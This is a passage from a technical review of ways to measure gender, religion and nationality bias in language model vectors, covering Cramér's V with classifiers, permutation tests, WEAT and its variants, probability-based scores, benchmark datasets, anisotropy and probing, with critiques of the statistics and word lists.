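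Related words make even the 5% significance threshold too easy to reach. In the salary list, 13 job titles ending in "engineer", from "aerospace engineer" to "biosystems engineer", are in the high-salary half, and only one, "audio engineer", is in the low-salary half. The vector for each title is an average that includes the vectors for "engineer", so the 13 titles will tend to fall on the same side, female or male. If they all moved from female to male together, V could change by about 0.05, which is more than half of what the salary comparison needs for significance. In effect, the list contains fewer than 473 independent jobs, but the exact number is unknown.

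### Two remedies

A permutation test can deal with related words. Instead of relying on a formula, a researcher measures how high V goes when the labels mean nothing:

1. Run the normal test and record V.
2. Shuffle the labels "male" and "female" among the protected words, so that "king", "aunt" and "nun" might end up in the same group.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels, sort the same jobs and calculate V again.
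4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 1,000 times.
5. Count how many shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one.

If 30 of the 1,000 shuffled runs reached the real score, the p-value would be 31/1,001, or about 0.03. The extra 1 in each number is the real run.

It matters which labels the researcher shuffles. Shuffling the job labels would be quicker, since the classifier would need no retraining, but it would treat the 13 engineering jobs as unrelated. Shuffling the labels of the protected words would leave every job with its own vector and salary group. The classifier's predictions for the engineering jobs would then still change together, so the shuffled scores would vary more and the real score would have to be higher to stand out. For lists made of pairs such as "king" and "queen", swapping labels within randomly chosen pairs would also keep royal titles, family words and other kinds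 of words evenly split between the two labels. Dusi and colleagues have published their code and word lists, so anyone could add this test.

Bergsma's 2013 correction for chance is simpler but does less. For a table with r rows and c columns, it starts from chi-squared divided by n and subtracts the expected contribution of chance:

φ² = χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1)

A negative result becomes zero. The corrected V is then

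V = √( φ² / (k − 1) ), where k = m − (m − 1)²/(n − 1)

and m is the smaller of r and c. (The adjustment to k is tiny unless there are very few words.)

The correction changes the scores for the 30/30 gender split only slightly for BERT, RoBERTa (0.42 to 0.40) and ELECTRA (0.29 to 0.26), but lowers DistilBERT's from 0.18 to 0.12. RoBERTa's score for two religions becomes zero. With four religions, BERT's score falls from 0.22 to 0.19 and DistilBERT's from 0.21 to 0.18, putting both below the 0.2 threshold. These corrected values may be slightly too low, because averaging tables over many runs already removes some of the chance variation. The correction still treats the words as independent, so it can't replace a permutation test.

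### How precise the scores are

Repeating the experiment seems to change the scores by 0.01 to 0.03, so they may be less precise than readers would expect from 100 runs. In a separate short account from 2024, Dusi reports scores for two of the models, also from 100 runs. BERT's score for gender and profession is 0.335 there, compared with 0.324 in the thesis, and RoBERTa's is 0.392, compared with 0.419.

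The gender tables may average ten runs rather than 100. Their counts have one decimal place, as averages over ten runs would, while averages over 100 would usually have two. These counts also reproduce all four published scores to the last digit, so either the researchers rounded the tables before calculating V or the tables average only ten runs. The number of runs can affect V. Dusi's example table for two religions, which averages ten runs and doesn't name the model, gives a V of 0.11, while the 100-run scores in the same account are 0.14 for BERT and 0.03 for RoBERTa.

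A larger problem is that the runs share nearly all their words. Each run is supposed to use 95% of the words, but the averaged tables still contain all 60 jobs. Perhaps the program left out only protected words, or someone scaled the counts back up. In either case, the runs measure how much the score changes when a few words or sentences are missing, not how much it would change with 60 different jobs.

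A rough calculation shows how much larger that uncertainty is. In BERT, the share of jobs on the female side differs by about 32 percentage points between female-leaning and male-leaning jobs. With 30 jobs in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 12 points, which gives a 95% interval for V of about 0.08 to 0.56. An association is likely, but its strength is very uncertain. Comparing two models on the same jobs is more precise than this interval suggests, because a badly chosen job affects both models. But showing that RoBERTa's association is stronger than BERT's would still require a word-by-word comparison.

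### Removing parts of the vectors

Dusi and colleagues ran two checks. One was meant to show that the classifier learns gender rather than responding to something unrelated in the vectors.

The researchers trained an auxiliary classifier on the gendered words and ranked the 768 entries of the vectors by the size of their weights. They then repeated the test with shorter vectors. One version kept only the highest-ranked entries, going down in steps from the top 90% to the top 10%, or about 76 entries. Another kept only the lowest-ranked entries, and a third used a random selection as a baseline.

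For gender and profession, keeping only the highest-ranked entries hardly changed the score in any of the four models, even with 90% of each vector removed. Keeping only the lowest-ranked entries lowered the score, and keeping random entries gave results in between. In most of the charts, the score fell most steeply when the top 10% of entries were removed. The information the classifier uses to sort the jobs is therefore concentrated in a fairly small part of the vector.

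That is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the part in question represents gender. The ranking comes from a classifier trained on the same protected words, so removing its highest-ranked entries would weaken a second classifier regardless of what the first had learned. A test on held-out gendered words would be more direct.

The check shows an improvement over the group's earlier methods. In the 2022 visual method, changing the number of entries from 50 to 300 almost eliminated its agreement with another bias measure. The final test, by contrast, gives nearly the same gender score with 76 entries as with 768.

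The result may not apply to religion. The researchers repeated the check for religion and nationality only with ELECTRA, which had the highest scores. The nationality score dropped sharply without the top 10% of entries, then levelled off and rose slightly at the end. The religion score declined less, and Dusi suggests that information about religion may be spread across more of the vector. For BERT and religion, the 2023 version of the test by Dusi and colleagues produced a V of about 0.34 with 235 selected entries, while the final version gives 0.14 with all 768. Other changes between the versions may explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown that BERT's religion score is as stable as its gender score.

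### Using fewer words

In the other check, Dusi and colleagues shrank the word lists by removing protected words and jobs at random, keeping 90%, 80% and so on, and ran the gender test 50 times at each size. The average scores changed little, rising slightly for BERT and DistilBERT and falling slightly for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. But the spread between runs grew from about 0.04 with the full lists to about 0.20 with the shortest.

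The steady averages are weak evidence that the scores are stable. With 20% of the jobs, only 12 are left, and chance alone would give an average V of about 0.23. A classifier trained on only about 20 gendered words is also likely to be worse at recognising gender, which would lower the score. These two effects may partly cancel out, keeping the average steady while less and less of it comes from the model.

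In the short account, Dusi concludes that 50 words per class are enough for stable scores and that a dozen can give an acceptable estimate. But in the thesis, Dusi notes that the variance grows substantially with only 10 to 15 words per property. The thesis fits the data better. It also casts doubt on the religion results, because the lists contain 20 Christian words, 17 Muslim ones, 14 Jewish ones and about a dozen Buddhist ones. The researchers tested the effect of shrinking the word lists only for gender, where they had 51 words per class.

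Chance adds more to V when there are fewer words, so the short account is also inaccurate in describing V as unaffected by the size of the dataset.

### Errors and doubtful words in the lists

The printed lists contain some mistakes. "Admire" appears twice among the positive verbs and "steal" twice among the negative ones, so there are 82 different verbs, not 84. The thesis counts 12 Buddhist words in the results but lists 11, including both "Dalai" and "Dalai Lama". The 2024 paper also prints a long block of job titles twice. The thesis does not, so this may be only a typesetting error.

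Several words are misspelled, including "socialable", "chaothic", "fraudolent" and "Siddharta". This matters because a model usually has no single token for a misspelled word and represents it as several fragments instead. The negative adjectives also include "gussy", probably a typo for "fussy", which is already on the list.

Other entries are doubtful because of their meaning:

- "Shy", "quiet" and "reserved" are positive adjectives, but "introverted" is negative.
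- "Delta force", "coast guard" and "public relations" are on the list of jobs, and the templates turn them into sentences about wanting to be one when I grow up.
- The "British" surnames include Williams and Jackson, which are also very common among Black Americans, so the list can't cleanly represent either a nationality or white people.
- More than a quarter of the gendered words are titles of nobility or religious offices, such as "viscountess" and "prior". Few of them have much to do with modern work.

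None of this is likely to have produced the main gender result, because the lists of men's and women's words are closely matched and the association appears in all four models. The nationality and religion scores are more vulnerable because most of them are smaller, and a few unusual examples can strongly affect a classifier that has only 11 to 20 examples of each group.

### Agreement with employment figures

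The 2022 visual method by Dusi and colleagues provides some outside evidence, since a job's position on the chart correlates at 0.56 with the percentage of women in that job. With 60 jobs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.36 to 0.71, so the difference from the 0.59 for scores based on "he" and "she" is far too small to matter. Both measures seem to reflect something about which jobs women do, although the chart position accounts for only about 31% of the variation between jobs.

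The percentages may not be employment figures. Dusi and colleagues show engineers as 2% female, but women made up 14% of architects and engineers in the United States in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012). That category is broader than engineers alone, but 2% still looks too low. WinoGender also includes percentages estimated from how often text refers to people in each job as women, and the researchers may have used that column by mistake. If so, the correlation would show that BERT's vectors agree with other text, which is less surprising than agreement with the labour market. The mistake might also explain why one of the splits has only 11 female-leaning jobs.

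### No clear results for Pythia

All the scores so far are from encoders. Dusi also tried the test on Pythia-160M, a small GPT-type model with 160 million parameters. Its developers saved copies at many points during pre-training, so researchers can look for when a bias appears.

The thesis describes tests for associations between gender and professions, and between religion and adjectives or verbs, in copies of the model saved from the first training step to about step 99,000. The scores varied widely and showed no steady rise or fall. Dusi then trained the finished model further on news articles, producing one version from left-leaning articles and another from right-leaning ones. The scores again showed no clear pattern over time, and they did not differ significantly between the two versions.

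The pre-training result is more worrying for the test. After one step of training, a model has learned practically nothing about words, so its score should reflect chance. By 99,000 steps, it has learned a lot about English, very probably including which pronouns usually go with "nurse". If the scores don't distinguish these two stages, the test most likely doesn't work well on this model. Dusi mentions two possible explanations: the test has low sensitivity, or models acquire bias in a complicated, uneven way.

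The templates may be part of the problem, because a GPT-type model can't draw on later words. The end of "The father looked at me" therefore has no effect on its vector for "father". Many of the gender templates begin with the gap or with "The" and the gap, so for Pythia they are nearly identical. The last layer is also a questionable choice, since in such a model it is mainly used to predict the next word, not to represent the current one. A fair test would use templates with the gap at the end and compare several layers.

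The news experiment is harder to interpret because left-leaning and right-leaning articles may not differ in how they associate gender with jobs, so even a sensitive test might find no difference. In the conclusion, Dusi describes the effects of training on bias as very limited, but the results show only that this test found no clear effect in one small model.

Dusi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the method could not be used on proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Llama, because users normally see only the models' text. This is true of GPT-4, but Meta has released the weights of Llama models for download, so researchers can read their vectors. Dusi later names Llama as a candidate for further work. But Llama is a GPT-type model like Pythia, so researchers would first need a version of the test that works on models of this kind.

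## Other measures of association inside a model and whether they agree

If BERT's vectors link nursing with women, other measures should show the link too. Most compare distances between vectors or the probabilities a model assigns to words. A few train a classifier, as the categorical association test does.

### Distances between word vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), adapted from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. If people sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. WEAT replaces the reaction times with cosines between word vectors. *Are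 We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes WEAT's ten standard tests, each of which has two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In one test, the targets are male and female names and the attributes are words about careers and families.

Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine between w and the words in A − average cosine between w and the words in B

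The effect size for the whole test is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

Suppose that s is 0.10 for "John", 0.06 for "Paul", 0.00 for "Amy" and −0.04 for "Joan". The average is 0.08 for the male names and −0.02 for the female names, and the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.054, so d is 0.10 / 0.054, or about 1.86. The maximum is 2 when the target lists have equal lengths. By a convention from psychology, a d of 0.8 counts as large.

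A large d can still be due to chance. WEAT checks for this with a permutation test, which divides the same target words into two equal groups in other ways and counts how often the difference is larger than the real one. Four names can be divided in only six ways, so even the perfect ordering in this example would occur by chance one time in six. Sixteen names, eight on each side, can be divided in 12,870 ways.

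WEAT is similar to the categorical association test. If all vectors have length 1, s(w) is the dot product of the vector for w and the difference between the average A and average B vectors. This makes it a linear classifier whose weights come from two averages instead of from training. In the WEAT test with maths and art words as targets and male and female terms as attributes, the gendered words define a direction and the other words get a position along it, as in the categorical association test.

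WEAT gives each word its own score, s(w), although Dusi and colleagues write that earlier geometric methods provide only an overall score, with no insight into single words. Their method needs only a small labelled dataset, which they present as a strength, but WEAT's test of names and careers uses just 32 words. Unlike their version of Cramér's V, WEAT has a signed score and a built-in significance test. The clearest advantage of the categorical association test is that it can compare more than two groups, such as four religions.

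### From words to sentences

WEAT assumes one fixed vector per word. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May et al., 2019) adapted it to models like BERT. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates such as "This is the ___" and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. For the sentence vector, SEAT uses the vector of a special marker placed before the first word in BERT and the vector of the last token in GPT-type models. Tan and Celis (2019) kept the templates but used the vector of the inserted word, as the categorical association test does.

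The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), by Guo and Caliskan (2021), uses real sentences from Reddit. A program draws one sentence at random for each word, takes the word's vector from it and calculates d. It repeats this many times with new sentences and combines the results:

combined d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the estimated sampling variance of one draw, and τ² is the variance between draws. If three draws with equal weights gave 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the combined d would be 0.6, and a researcher could still see the spread. The categorical association test averages each word's vectors first, which removes that spread, so CEAT is better suited to associations that appear in only some contexts.

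### Probabilities of words

BERT learned to fill gaps, so a researcher can also measure bias from the words it prefers. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, give the example of "___ is a doctor", where BERT assigns a probability of 62% to "he" and 32% to "she". But BERT might prefer "he" in almost any such sentence. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this by hiding the job as well:

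association of "he" with "doctor" = log( P("he" in "___ is a doctor") / P("he" in "___ is a ___") )

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose BERT gave "he" 50% and "she" 20% when the job was hidden. The associations would be log(0.62/0.50) = 0.22 and log(0.32/0.20) = 0.47, so the score would be about −0.25. By this score, "doctor" would favour "she", although "he" is still the more likely word. Dusi and colleagues checked their 2022 chart with a plain difference in probabilities, which does not correct for how likely each word is when the job is hidden.

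Kurita and colleagues tested their score and WEAT on BERT with five of WEAT's topics. Their score was significant at the 1% level on all five, and WEAT's on none. They concluded that theirs was more sensitive, but the comparison was uneven. For their own score, they replaced the target lists with a few common words such as "he", "she", "black" and "white", while for WEAT they kept the original lists, minus any names missing from BERT's vocabulary. On race and pleasantness, WEAT had the larger effect size, 1.00 compared with 0.89.

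The correction also seems incomplete. BERT associated 88.5% of job titles, 80% of positive character traits and 79% of negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she". A stereotype would normally link some traits to men and others to women, so a general bias towards "he" probably explains much of this result. Dusi's classifier was similarly skewed towards men.

Ahn and Oh (2021) extended the method to any number of groups in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*. Their Categorical Bias score calculates the same corrected log probability for every nationality, takes the variance across nationalities, and averages the result:

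CB = average, over all templates and attributes, of the variance across groups of log( P(group, attribute shown) / P(group, attribute hidden) )

If the logs for three nationalities were 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6, the variance would be about 0.21. With only two groups, the variance is a quarter of the square of Kurita's score. This measure needs fewer labels than the categorical association test because the researcher doesn't have to sort the attributes into good and bad. Like V, it has no sign, so a high score for "criminal" could mean that the model associates the word unusually strongly with one nationality or unusually weakly with one, and only the separate logs show which.

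### Pairs of sentences

Two benchmarks use sentences that crowd workers wrote. Nadeem and colleagues introduced one of them in *StereoSet* (2020). Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless version, for example "Our housekeeper is a Mexican", "Our housekeeper is an American" and "Our housekeeper is a round". An ideal model prefers the stereotype in 50% of items and always ranks the sensible versions above the meaningless one. The combined score is

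L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotype, and L is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful version. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. The meaningless versions are a useful control, because a model that chose at random would otherwise look perfectly fair.

CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues (2020), compares sentences that differ in only a word or two, covering nine attributes such as age and disability. A pair might be "Old people are forgetful" and "Young people are forgetful". A program hides each shared word in turn and adds up the logs of the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

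score = log P("people") + log P("are") + log P("forgetful"), each given the rest of the sentence

The final figure is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher. The sum leaves out "old" and "young", so it doesn't matter which of them is more common in text.

Neither benchmark requires word lists, and both cover stereotypes that are hard to express as a table of jobs. But someone still has to decide which sentence expresses the stereotype, and Blodgett and colleagues (2021) found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and faulty items in both datasets. The percentages also don't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, much as V doesn't measure how far a job lies from the classifier's surface.

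### An earlier use of classifiers

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, used a classifier to test two debiasing methods. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed deleting the gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words, so that "nurse" would be no closer to "she" than to "he". Other researchers had trained vectors meant to keep gender in a single entry, which a user could drop.

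Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that leaned most strongly towards "he" or "she" in the original vectors, 2,500 for each. They trained a support vector machine on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of these words, then used it to predict the original lean of the other 4,000. Unlike Dusi's SVM, this one could separate the two groups with a curved surface. It classified about 89% of words correctly after the first kind of debiasing and 97% after the second, compared with 98% to 99% before debiasing and 50% by chance. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to other words with a female stereotype.

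Any measure that relies on distance from gendered words could miss this bias. WEAT with male and female terms could show almost no bias in such vectors, and the categorical association test might miss it too. The test's classifier learns from words like "father" and "queen", which debiasing doesn't change, so it would probably rely on the direction that debiasing removed from the job words. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier learned from the stereotyped words themselves, so it could use whatever pattern remained. However, their labels came from an earlier set of vectors, whereas WinoGender's job percentages come from outside the model.

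The main differences are as follows:

| Measure | Based on | Groups | Labels for jobs or traits | Score for one word | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical association test | Word vectors | Two or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| WEAT and CEAT | Word vectors | Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEAT | Sentence vectors | Two | Yes | Per sentence | Yes |
| Kurita and colleagues | Word probabilities | Two | Only for the effect size | Yes | Yes |
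| Categorical Bias score | Word probabilities | Two or more | No | Yes | No |
| StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs | Probabilities in sentences | Two per item | Yes, per sentence | No | Yes |
| Gonen and Goldberg | Word vectors | Two | Yes, from older vectors | Yes | Yes |

### Comparisons from 2022

Two studies from 2022 tested whether different measures of association inside a model agree. They used BERT and other models that are now old, and they predate the categorical association test.

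Delobelle and colleagues first tested whether the bland templates were neutral. They drew 20 random sets of stereotypically male and female jobs and used SEAT to measure BERT's gender bias on each set with each of eleven templates. If the templates were neutral, a set on which BERT showed bias with one template should also show bias with the others.

With sentence vectors, scores from different templates often disagreed. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a correlation of −0.07. For "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___", the correlation was −0.48. Using the vector of the inserted word gave much better agreement, with the correlation for the first pair rising to 0.86. This supports Dusi's choice of word vectors. The correlations between templates are still well below 1, which suggests that averaging over several templates is sensible.

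They then compared the measures with one another across five models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. SEAT and two of its variants agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.76, 0.81 and 0.89. But Kurita's score correlated negatively with all three, between −0.14 and −0.49. Both kinds of score should rise with bias, so a developer choosing the least biased of the five models could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which score they used. CrowS-Pairs had correlations of 0.50, 0.78 and 0.94 with three of the other internal scores and close to zero with the fourth.

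Five models are too few for most of these correlations to mean much, and the study's evidence on templates is stronger. The study marks correlations as small as 0.47 as significant at the 5% level, which would be about right for 20 observations. With five, a correlation has to reach about 0.88. Unless each model contributed several scores, only the 0.89 and the 0.94 are significant, and the negative correlations with Kurita's score could easily be due to chance.

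Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, compared measures across eight bias tests within each model. The tests covered gender, race, disability, illness and combinations of race and gender, as well as flowers and insects. Besides BERT and GPT-2, they used ELMo, an older model that also produces contextual vectors, and OPT and BLOOM, two GPT-type models from 2022. These are the correlations:

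| | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT with sentence vectors and SEAT with word vectors | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SEAT with sentence vectors and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| SEAT with word vectors and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

With eight tests, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.71 to be significant, and seven of the 15 correlations are. The measures agree well in ELMo but inconsistently in the other models. Kurita's score, which works only for BERT among these models, had correlations of 0.23, −0.14 and −0.12 with the other three measures.

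The negative figure for BERT comes from two tests that compare European-American men with African-American women. SEAT gives effect sizes of about −0.5 for them with sentence vectors and 1.4 to 1.5 with word vectors. The choice of vector can therefore reverse the apparent bias even when the model and the measure are otherwise the same. Without these two tests, the correlation changes from −0.44 to about 0.43, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to how the two versions compare on a subject such as gender.

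Some of the earlier disagreement was due to programming errors. Husse and Spitz found that the original SEAT code, which Tan and Celis had built on, retrieved ELMo's vectors for characters instead of tokens. Correcting the code changed ELMo's effect size for male and female names with career and family words from −0.38 to 1.38. BERT's effect size on the same test also rose, from −0.34 to 1.05, which Husse and Spitz attribute to cleaner templates and a different version of the model. CEAT's results were easier to reproduce.

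Small differences in wording also affected the scores. One test of stereotypes about African-American women includes "fried-chicken", which the CEAT study had shortened to "chicken". Husse and Spitz think this kind of shortening explains why GPT-2's effect size was −0.19 in the CEAT study and 0.48 in theirs. Kurita's score was even more sensitive to the word lists, because rare words got probabilities too small for the program to handle.

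The evidence on how to treat words with several tokens is mixed. Husse and Spitz found no real difference between using the first token, the last token and the average. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee et al., 2023) reports a WEAT result on disability that was significant and negative with the first token but not significant with the average, so a researcher who tried both could choose which result to publish.

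In their abstract, Delobelle and colleagues advise against measures based on vectors, but in their conclusion they recommend Tan and Celis's version of SEAT alongside probability-based measures. The recommendation seems more consistent with their results, since the word vectors gave steadier scores than the sentence vectors. The categorical association test also uses word vectors, but that doesn't show that its scores would agree with those of other measures. The closest evidence of agreement is the correlation, moderate at best, between the 2022 chart and BERT's preference for "he" or "she".

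### Crowded vectors

Anisotropy, where vectors spread out much more in a few directions than in the rest, is a further problem for all measures based on cosines. It occurs in many language models, and often the vectors all point roughly the same way, so two random words can have a cosine close to 1.

A two-dimensional example shows why this is misleading. The word vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. If 10 is the average of the first entry across the whole vocabulary, it carries no information about either word. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

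WEAT subtracts one average cosine from another and divides by the standard deviation, so a distortion that affected all words equally would mostly cancel out. But a distortion that affects the word lists differently can still change the result. For example, if the dominant direction reflects how common a word is, a list of rare names would differ from a list of common names along that direction. This could raise or lower the effect size even if the model linked both lists equally with pleasant words.

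Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tried to correct the problem with a procedure called whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. Whitening subtracts the average and then rescales the space so that the vectors spread out equally in every direction. The researchers estimated μ and Σ for each model from up to 100,000 samples, mostly of Wikipedia text, then ran the ten standard WEAT tests with and without whitening.

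The table gives their results for five of the seven models. The similarity columns contain rank correlations between cosines and people's ratings of how closely pairs of words are related.

| | Average cosine between random vectors | Agreement with similarity ratings, before | Agreement after whitening | WEAT tests that changed significance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 3 |
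| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 5 |

GloVe, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector. Whitening reduced the average cosine to 0.04 or less in every model. The other two models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads the vectors out. They had four and three changes, respectively.

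Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of race, including all three of BERT's. BERT's association between gender and science or art became significant, as d rose from 0.48 to 1.15. Uncorrected scores can therefore be too high or too low.

The GPT-2 results are the best evidence that the uncorrected scores can be wrong. Before whitening, GPT-2 appeared to associate weapons with pleasant words and musical instruments with unpleasant ones (d = −0.87). There is little reason to expect this from a model trained on ordinary text. After whitening, the association was in the expected direction (d = 1.05).

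The case for whitening is weaker in less extreme models. It slightly reduced word2vec's agreement with people's ratings, and BERT's agreement with ratings of whole sentences fell from 0.63 to 0.58. In 29 of the 70 cases, either the significance changed or d moved by more than 0.5, so the results clearly depend on the correction, although a change in significance can be trivial, such as a p-value moving from 0.04 to 0.06. Ono and colleagues used only one source of text for most of the models and didn't test how much the choice of source matters. They recommend reporting the scores with and without whitening.

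### Whether a linear classifier avoids the problem

The categorical association test doesn't use cosines, and Dusi and colleagues mention anisotropy as a weakness of earlier geometric methods. A linear classifier avoids part of this problem because its constant term can cancel a large component that every vector shares. In the example above, the boundary where the second entry is zero separates (10, 1) from (10, −1) just as well as it separates (0, 1) from (0, −1).

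There is some evidence that a linear classifier can find a meaningful direction in the vectors of GPT-type models from only 50 words. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a linear SVM instead of cosines because of anisotropy. It trained the SVM on 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words in four chatbot models with seven or eight billion parameters. The positions of other words along the resulting direction correlated with people's pleasantness ratings at 0.75 to 0.87. Dusi's test has no such check for gender or religion.

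Those correlations use the vector of each word's last token. They were 0.63 to 0.80 with the average of all the word's token vectors and 0.37 to 0.71 with the first token's vector. In a GPT-type model, only the last token's vector can include information from the whole word, so the averaging in Dusi's test may be another reason for its unclear results on Pythia.

But a linear SVM is still sensitive to unequal spread. It measures the gap between the groups in the original units, so it gives more weight to directions in which the numbers are large. If the male and female words form two tight clusters, 4 units apart in one direction and 1 unit apart in another, the SVM gives the first direction four times as much weight. If vectors in general have a spread of 4 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, whitening changes the distances to 1 and 2, and the second direction gets twice as much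 weight as the first. Some jobs would probably change sides, which would change V.

Linear discriminant analysis accounts for the spread, but Dusi and colleagues probably had too few training words for it to work well. Ono's procedure avoids this problem by estimating the spread from up to 100,000 samples of other text. A researcher could whiten the vectors this way, train the SVM on the same gendered words and compare V with and without whitening. If BERT's score for gender and profession stayed near 0.32, anisotropy would probably not explain it.

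## What can be inferred when a classifier finds an association

If BERT's score for gender and profession survived both whitening and a permutation test, calling the model biased would still require showing that the vectors contain a link between gender and jobs, that the model uses this link, and that the link is wrong.

### From a score to encoded information

Dusi describes the categorical association test as a form of probing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. The case for probes is that if one can separate two kinds of words it was not trained on, the words' vectors must differ in some way that correlates with the distinction.

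But a probe also learns from its training examples, so part of its success may be its own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large that part can be. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it throughout, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No grammatical pattern leads to such labels, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

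| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have learned almost any labelling. This is another reason for Dusi's choice of a linear classifier, besides the shortage of training words. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, despite having about 40,000 training sentences.

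Hewitt and Liang also trained a linear probe on a network with random weights, which received ELMo's basic word vectors as input. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a model learned grammar from context. The same baseline would be useful for the categorical association test. If a copy of BERT with random weights had a V near 0.32, the score would have little to do with what BERT learned.

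*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as rather trivial, because each word keeps one random label and a probe does best by memorising them, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random categories, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. One likely reason for the high score is that the vectors contain each word's identity, so random labels attached to words can be partly recovered from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how much information it takes to transmit both the probe and the labels, which gives a probe that memorises a worse score.

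The best argument for the categorical association test is probably that its classifier sorts different words from the ones it was trained on, which makes memorisation less of a concern than in most probes. Apart from the few words on both the training and test lists, the classifier can't have memorised which category a job belongs to.

### What else the classifier may have learned

When a classifier is tested on different words from those it was trained on, features other than gender may carry over. The classifier learns whatever separates the two training lists, and they differ in more than gender. Of the 51 female words that Dusi and colleagues used, 14 end in "-ess", including "viscountess" and "prioress", compared with one of the male words, "marquess". Many of the 14 are rarer than their male counterparts ("prior" is an everyday adjective), and BERT's tokenizer probably splits some of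 them into several tokens. The classifier could therefore partly learn to separate rare, fragmented words from common, whole ones. If the names of female-leaning jobs were also rarer, V would rise even if nothing in the vectors connected those jobs with women.

Hewitt and Liang give an example of a probe misled in this way. Their large network probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, apparently because of the final "-s", while their linear probe did so much less often. They suggest that the network could combine two clues, that a word is part of a name and that it looks plural, into a category that the model itself might not represent. A linear classifier is less able to combine clues, but it can still rely on a single misleading one.

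Differences in topic between the lists cause a similar problem. Only the Muslim list includes rulers, so the classifier could place negative adjectives that often describe rulers on the Muslim side for that reason alone.

A permutation test would not reveal these problems. Shuffling the labels "male" and "female" among the training words breaks their link with word rarity as well as with gender, so the real score would still stand out from the shuffled scores. The checks in the 2024 paper, which removed parts of the vectors, have the same limitation.

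A more useful control would be a second classifier trained to separate common from rare gender-neutral words. If it sorted the jobs in nearly the same way as the gender classifier, the score would be hard to interpret as gender bias. A simpler check would be to remove the "-ess" words and repeat the test.

The wording of the sentences can also affect what a classifier finds. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a study of whether models represent being tested, Noël (2026) found that directions built from different items in the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different wordings.

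### When a classifier finds nothing

A low score may also mean either that the association is absent or that the test is too weak to find it. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) worked out when a probe can tell texts about one group, such as women, from texts about another, such as men. Their theory concerns probes scored on the group itself, not on stereotyped words.

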